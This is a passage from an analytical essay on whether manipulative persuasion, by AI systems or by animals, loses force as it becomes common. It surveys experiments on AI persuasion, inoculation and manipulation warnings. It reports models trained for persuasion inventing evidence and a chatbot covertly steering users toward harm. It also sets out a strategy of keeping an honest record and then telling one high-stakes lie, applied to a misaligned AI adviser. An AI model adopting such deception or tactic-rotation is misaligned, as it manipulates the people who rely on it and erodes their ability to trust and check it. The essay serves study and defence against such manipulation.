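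Some of the most effective AI tactics may be especially hard to recognise because they look like good argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with language models that used one of eight strategies. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so part of the gain came from claims that only looked like evidence. Readers can't easily resist this, because honest experts also use many facts and few people will check twenty claims after a ten-minute chat.

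Between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. A change of opinion can therefore outlast the conversation that caused it, but this result doesn't show how persuasive a second or hundredth such conversation would be. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was more persuasive than human experts at one point in time. To see whether AI loses persuasive power as such conversations become common, researchers would have to keep making the comparison.

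For *Talk2AI* (2026), Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues had 770 Italian adults talk to a language model once a week for four weeks. Each participant kept the same model and reported after every session how much their opinion had changed, how firmly they held it and how human the model seemed. The 3,080 conversations make it possible to check whether a model has less influence in the fourth week than in the first. But they can't show whether models lose influence as such conversations become more common, because all the participants took part in spring 2025 and the researchers didn't vary how many other people were having similar conversations. The self-reports may also miss changes of opinion that participants didn't notice.

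Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, found an effect that faded within minutes. They had 1,283 people play a game in groups of up to five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to give towards preventing an imaginary flood. If the group gave at least six tokens per player, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was an 80 percent chance that they would all lose everything. In some groups, each player talked to an AI assistant before making a final choice.

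An assistant that urged generosity increased contributions in the first round, but the effect then faded, while one that urged selfishness remained effective throughout. Groups without an assistant reached the target in an average of 3.75 of the five rounds, compared with 4.2 to 4.3 for groups whose assistant urged generosity and 2.0 to 2.5 for groups whose assistant urged selfishness.

The generous assistant's effect could have faded without players learning to resist it. Players kept talking to it about as much as before, and groups without an assistant already reached the target three-quarters of the time, which left little room for improvement. The selfish assistant suggested larger changes, typically cutting two or three tokens, while the generous one suggested adding about one. The selfish assistant's influence could also continue through the other players, because groups that failed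 in one round tended to give less in the next.

Players with the most effective selfish assistant, which tailored its arguments to them, earned bonuses 28 percent smaller than players who had none, but they kept following its advice. They saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell how much of the loss they had caused. Every player in a group had the same kind of assistant, so the experiment repeated a tactic without varying how many people encountered it.

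An older experiment did vary the mix of messages, though it studied suspected authorship rather than a persuasive tactic. In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts after reading their profiles. Participants distrusted hosts whose profiles they thought AI had written, but only when they thought people had written some of the others. When they thought AI had written every profile, they trusted the hosts about as much as when they thought people had written them all. Suspicion of AI text may therefore be greatest while it appears alongside human writing, and ease once there is no human writing to compare it with.

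## Keeping a tactic effective by varying it or using it rarely

Fork-tailed drongos use many different false alarm calls to steal food. These African birds follow meerkats, pied babblers and other animals, and often warn them honestly when a predator approaches. But when one of these animals finds something large to eat, a drongo may give a false alarm and take the food while the finder runs for cover. In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert and recorded 688 attempted thefts. Each drongo had between 9 and 32 alarm calls. The birds used 51 kinds of call in false alarms, including 45 that they copied from other species.

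To find out whether variety helps, the researchers gave food to 22 babblers, played each one three drongo alarms 20 minutes apart, and timed how long it took to go back to feeding. The babblers' responses became shorter when all three alarms were the same, but stayed about as long when the third was different. This happened whether the drongo's own alarm was followed by a copied starling alarm or the other way round, so the babblers were responding to the change and not just to a more frightening call.

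Wild drongos seem to take advantage of this. When they repeatedly tried to rob the same target, they changed their call about three-quarters of the time, and they were more likely to change it after a failure. Drongos that switched after a failure were more likely to get the food than those that repeated the same call, though this comparison rests on only 60 attempts and was barely statistically significant. Flower and colleagues caution that targets may learn to ignore a drongo's whole repertoire, and that animals able to recognise individuals could stop believing a particular drongo whichever call it gave. The playback experiment changed the call only once, so it can't show how long varying the call keeps working.

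The babblers in that experiment learned from their own encounters. Reed warblers also learn from their neighbours, which makes them a closer example of a tactic losing power as it becomes common. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the warblers' nests, and the warblers defend themselves by mobbing female cuckoos. Most female cuckoos in Britain are grey and look like sparrowhawks, but some are reddish-brown. In 2012 Rose Thorogood and Nick Davies placed model cuckoos at some nests and let neighbouring warblers watch the mobbing. According to the University of Cambridge, the watchers then mobbed cuckoos more, but only those of the colour they had seen mobbed. As one colour becomes common, local warblers become alert to it, and a cuckoo of the other colour is more likely to get past them. The warblers are selective about what they copy, since Davies and Welbergen found in *Social transmission of a host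 defense against cuckoo parasitism* that watching neighbours mob a harmless parrot had no effect on them.

Cuckoos may have two colours for a different reason. *Common cuckoo females may escape male sexual harassment by color polymorphism* reports that male cuckoos tried more persistently to mate with grey decoys than with reddish ones, so the reddish colour may help females avoid males. Some biologists think male-like colours do the same for female damselflies. But the warblers' learning would be just as narrow whatever the origin of the colours.

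A tactic can also regain its power when it becomes rare. At Wicken Fen in England, cuckoos laid eggs in 24 percent of reed warbler nests in 1985 but only 1 percent in 2012. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed warbler hosts fine-tune their defenses to track three decades of cuckoo decline*, found that the warblers mobbed cuckoos and rejected foreign eggs less as cuckoos declined. *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences* found that warblers rejected foreign eggs only if they had both encountered a cuckoo themselves and picked up signs of one from their neighbours. Where cuckoos are scarce, few warblers will have done both. This gives cuckoos another reason to be secretive. But a single cuckoo can't make the warblers less defensive by laying fewer eggs, because the other cuckoos will go on laying.

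### How much a larger repertoire adds

Suppose, for illustration, that a tactic works on someone with probability 0.6 the first time and half as often each time after that. However many times a sender repeats it, the expected number of successes per person is

0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 + … = 1.2

Ten unrelated tactics would succeed 12 times in total. But if each encounter with one tactic also halved the success rate of the other nine, all ten together would succeed only 1.2 times, the same as one tactic alone.

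Between these extremes, an encounter with one tactic reduces the success of every other tactic by a fraction d. The table compares a sender who uses ten tactics in turn with one who has an unlimited supply and never repeats one. The second sender succeeds 0.6/d times in total.

| Reduction in other tactics' success, d | Successes per person with ten tactics | Successes per person with unlimited tactics |
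|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | No limit |
| 5% | 7.0 | 12 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 6 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Varying tactics helps much less if resistance to one carries over even slightly to the others. If each encounter weakens every other tactic by 5 percent, an endless supply of new tactics achieves no more than ten unrelated ones would. At 20 percent, ten tactics achieve almost as much as an endless supply.

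The example assumes that people never forget. If they forgot each encounter within a year, a sender who used a single tactic once a year would average 0.6 successes a year indefinitely. After two years, that sender would have matched the total of 1.2 successes that constant use could ever produce, and the tactic would still work as well as it did at first.

The example also assumes that people learn from being targeted, which they may not. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) exposed 120 people to manipulative answers from language models. They reported that people recovered from the effects 28 percent more slowly after three or more of these encounters. This is only a weak reason to doubt that people learn, because the measure of recovery comes from a mathematical model, and slower recovery from past manipulation doesn't show that the next attempt would work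 better.

### The trick, the family or the sender

The value of a large repertoire depends on whether people learn to resist a particular trick, a whole group of similar tricks, or anything from the same sender. Vervet monkeys can learn to ignore a group of calls with similar meanings. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes experiments in which a vervet repeatedly heard a recording of another monkey's leopard alarm when there was no leopard. The listener soon stopped responding, but still responded strongly to the same monkey's eagle alarm. Vervets also have two calls that sound different but both mean that a rival group is near. A listener that had learned to ignore one of these calls from a particular monkey largely ignored the other too. If people learn this way, rewording a familiar sales pitch won't restore its power.

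Siberian jays seem to judge an alarm call by who gives it. They live in small groups, and neighbours sometimes give false hawk alarms to get at a group's food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played hawk alarms to jays that were feeding alone. The jays left within 0.3 seconds on average if the call came from a former member of their group, but took about 9 seconds if it came from a stranger. In a second experiment, they took 20 seconds to leave after a neighbour's call and 15 after a stranger's, a difference that was not significant. Undisturbed jays left after about 45 seconds, so the birds didn't completely ignore calls from neighbours or strangers.

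The jays' distrust is reasonable, because the researchers observed a false alarm about every five days but a perched hawk only about once every eight and a half months, or roughly 50 false alarms for each hawk. A neighbour with a more varied set of alarms would gain little if the jays distrusted all its alarms. The experiment doesn't show how the jays decide whom to trust. They may remember individual voices or trust calls that resemble their own.

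The evidence on people comes mostly from studies of *inoculation*, which teaches people about a manipulative technique before they encounter it. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) tested a 15-minute online game in which players learn six techniques by building a fake-news business. In one experiment, 1,216 players rated the reliability of real posts, most of which used those techniques, on a seven-point scale. The average rating fell from 2.58 before the game to 2.22 after. In the other, about 970 players rated the accuracy of false headlines that didn't use the techniques, and the average fell from 2.52 to 2.41. The standardised drops were 0.37 and 0.10, so about a quarter of the protection seems to have carried over to headlines that didn't use the techniques.

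Even that much transfer is uncertain. The improvement appeared with only one of the two sets of headlines, and neither experiment had a comparison group that didn't play the game. In the first experiment, players also rated genuine news slightly less reliable afterwards, by the same standardised 0.10, so some may simply have become more suspicious of everything. In the second experiment, ratings of genuine headlines didn't change overall, which counts against that explanation. A better test would train people against one technique and test them on another, as Roozenbeek and colleagues recommend.

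Sources disagree about whether inoculation protects people against tactics the training did not cover. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that people also resisted arguments that were not in the training. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review, calls inoculation ineffective against unexpected or novel techniques. Both could be right if people learn to resist new arguments of a familiar kind but not new kinds of trick. The hospital staff in San Diego resisted one phishing lure but fell for another, which also suggests that such learning is narrow.

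Variety may even weaken people's resistance to a technique they have learned about. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, training against emotional manipulation reduced engagement with posts that used it, but only when every post in the feed was invented and used that technique. The training had no effect when the feed also included other techniques or real tweets.

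### Warnings about a sender with many tactics

Warning people about a manipulative sender can work even when the sender keeps changing tactics. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that secretly tried to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. The chatbot switched among the 17 tactics available to it. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open an explanation of the tactic and the chatbot's hidden aim. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's goal than the beliefs of participants who saw no warnings.

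Participants who saw the warnings also rated the chatbot as less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned, which suggests they distrusted it as a source. The experiment can't separate this distrust from the effect of the labels on individual replies, because the same people experienced both. Gallegos and colleagues had found that labelling a message as written by AI didn't make it less persuasive, so learning that a sender has a hidden aim may weaken persuasion much more than learning that it is a machine.

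The labels were unusually accurate because they came from the chatbot's own record of which tactic it had chosen. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either. A real warning system would have no access to a manipulator's plans, so it would miss some tactics and probably flag some honest advice. The 78 percent therefore better reflects what people can do with good information than what a working product would achieve.

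People who learn about AI persuasion don't necessarily reject all of it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people acted as a language model in training. Afterwards, they showed signs of resisting potentially manipulative persuasion and viewed ethical recommendations more favourably. If they can reliably tell the two apart, they can resist a range of related tactics while still benefiting from honest advice.

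### Automated search for new tactics

Finding a new tactic used to take a person time and imagination, which limited how many tactics they had. A program can now generate and test many more. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes an evolutionary search that started with 35 debate strategies in seven categories and was designed to keep them varied while looking for stronger ones. If finding new tactics took almost no effort, a sender could replace each one before people learned to resist it. Each tactic would still lose power if it became common (negative frequency dependence), but this would no longer limit how much the sender deceived people.

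This argument holds only if the new tactics differ in ways that matter to the audience, and there may be few such differences. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 11 strategies, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, and describes them as spanning the major dimensions of persuasion. Smith and colleagues sorted their 17 tactics into three kinds of pressure. But researchers chose these categories, and a single category can cover many tricks. "False information", for example, covers every possible lie. A short list therefore limits a sender only if people learn to resist whole categories.

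The strategies a model learns when it is free to choose its own are more informative. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The reward depended mainly on how far a juror model moved towards a guilty verdict. They tracked 42 strategies and classed 11 as misaligned because they distort facts or coerce the listener. Training mainly increased three of these: inventing evidence, misrepresenting real evidence and pressing the juror to change its belief. Against a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

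The prosecutors therefore came to rely heavily on a few kinds of tactics, even though honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. But the juror was a fixed evaluator with no memory of earlier trials, so the prosecutors had no incentive to vary their tactics. An audience that remembered being misled might have pushed them to find more strategies. The experiment shows that search can settle on a few strong tactics when there is no penalty for repetition, but it doesn't show how many tactics search would find if there were one.

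Searching for tactics also requires a good stand-in for the people they are meant to persuade. Testing thousands of tactics on real people would be slow, and would give them a chance to learn and warn each other. Testing on other models is easier, but *Train Yourself as an LLM* suggests that such tests may overestimate how easily people are persuaded. Its evidence comes from MakeMePay, a scenario in which one model tries to talk another into giving it money.

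Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring political messages to each person added little to their persuasiveness, so differences between people may not offer an endless source of effective variations. Comparisons by Jiang and colleagues suggest that current models also tend to repeat themselves, though a search that rewards variety could reduce this repetition more easily than it could change what people find convincing.

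### A lie told once

A sender who needs to deceive people only once doesn't need a repertoire of tactics, because it doesn't matter that the same tactic would fail the next time. In the formula for a sole sender, the prevalence loss is x·s′(x), which approaches zero as the tactic becomes rarer.

Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, studied this choice for governments that have a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon. Using such a resource usually risks revealing it, so a government must decide when to use it and when to save it for something more important. Suppose, for illustration, that a trick works only once. Each month brings a 10 percent chance of an opportunity worth 100, and otherwise an opportunity worth 1. There is also a 5 percent risk each month that the trick will become useless before the next opportunity. If W is the value of waiting for the large prize,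 then

W = 0.95 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × W)

which makes W about 66. The sender should therefore let every small opportunity pass. Anyone watching would see an honest record until the month when the large prize appeared. Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large, and that better observation technology could increase the potential for deception.

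The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* applies similar reasoning to advanced AI. In its example, a politician's AI adviser has been right many times and now falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. The politician has little reason to doubt this claim more than the AI's earlier claims, which were surprising but true. Asking the AI for opposing evidence doesn't help, because it offers only weak counterarguments. The essay assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive, perhaps because someone has tampered with its training, and that nobody has taken precautions.

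An honest record makes a lie more believable, much as the rare-enemy effect protects an unusual predator. But large stakes justify more suspicion. Under the earlier rule for rejecting messages, weak evidence of deception is enough to reject a message if believing a lie would do enough harm, even when lies are rare. Someone about to dismiss a trusted adviser because of a claim therefore has good reason to check it elsewhere, however reliable its source has been.

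The essay responds that the important lie may look like routine advice, and that people who stop to check will lose out to rivals who don't. This is a serious problem for small decisions that become important later, but less so for the dismissal of an adviser, which is rare and obviously important. The politician in the essay also encounters a fabricated report, synthetic emails from constituents and a misled chief of staff. Even if the lie has a single purpose, it takes many messages to support, and each gives somebody another chance to notice it. A second AI could help if it had independent information and could report the lie. The essay recommends this, but expresses doubt that competing AIs would always want to expose one another.

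Telling a lie only once keeps the sender from weakening it through repetition, but people may already resist lies of that kind if others have told them. A lie that nobody has tried on its intended audience may also fail, whereas a fraudster's script has usually kept working through many attempts.

Once a lie is discovered, distrust of the sender could make its other tactics useless too. The sender may be able to avoid this by disguising its identity. For example, a fraudster can write from a new address, and text from a distrusted AI model can reach people under someone else's name. Flower and colleagues suggest that natural selection may similarly favour deceivers that can disguise their identity.

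People may also keep listening to a sender they distrust because its honest messages are too useful to ignore. Drongos give real warnings as well as false ones, and animals that feed near them can spend less time watching for predators and more time finding food. A babbler that ignored every drongo would lose less food to false alarms, but it would have to watch for predators itself.
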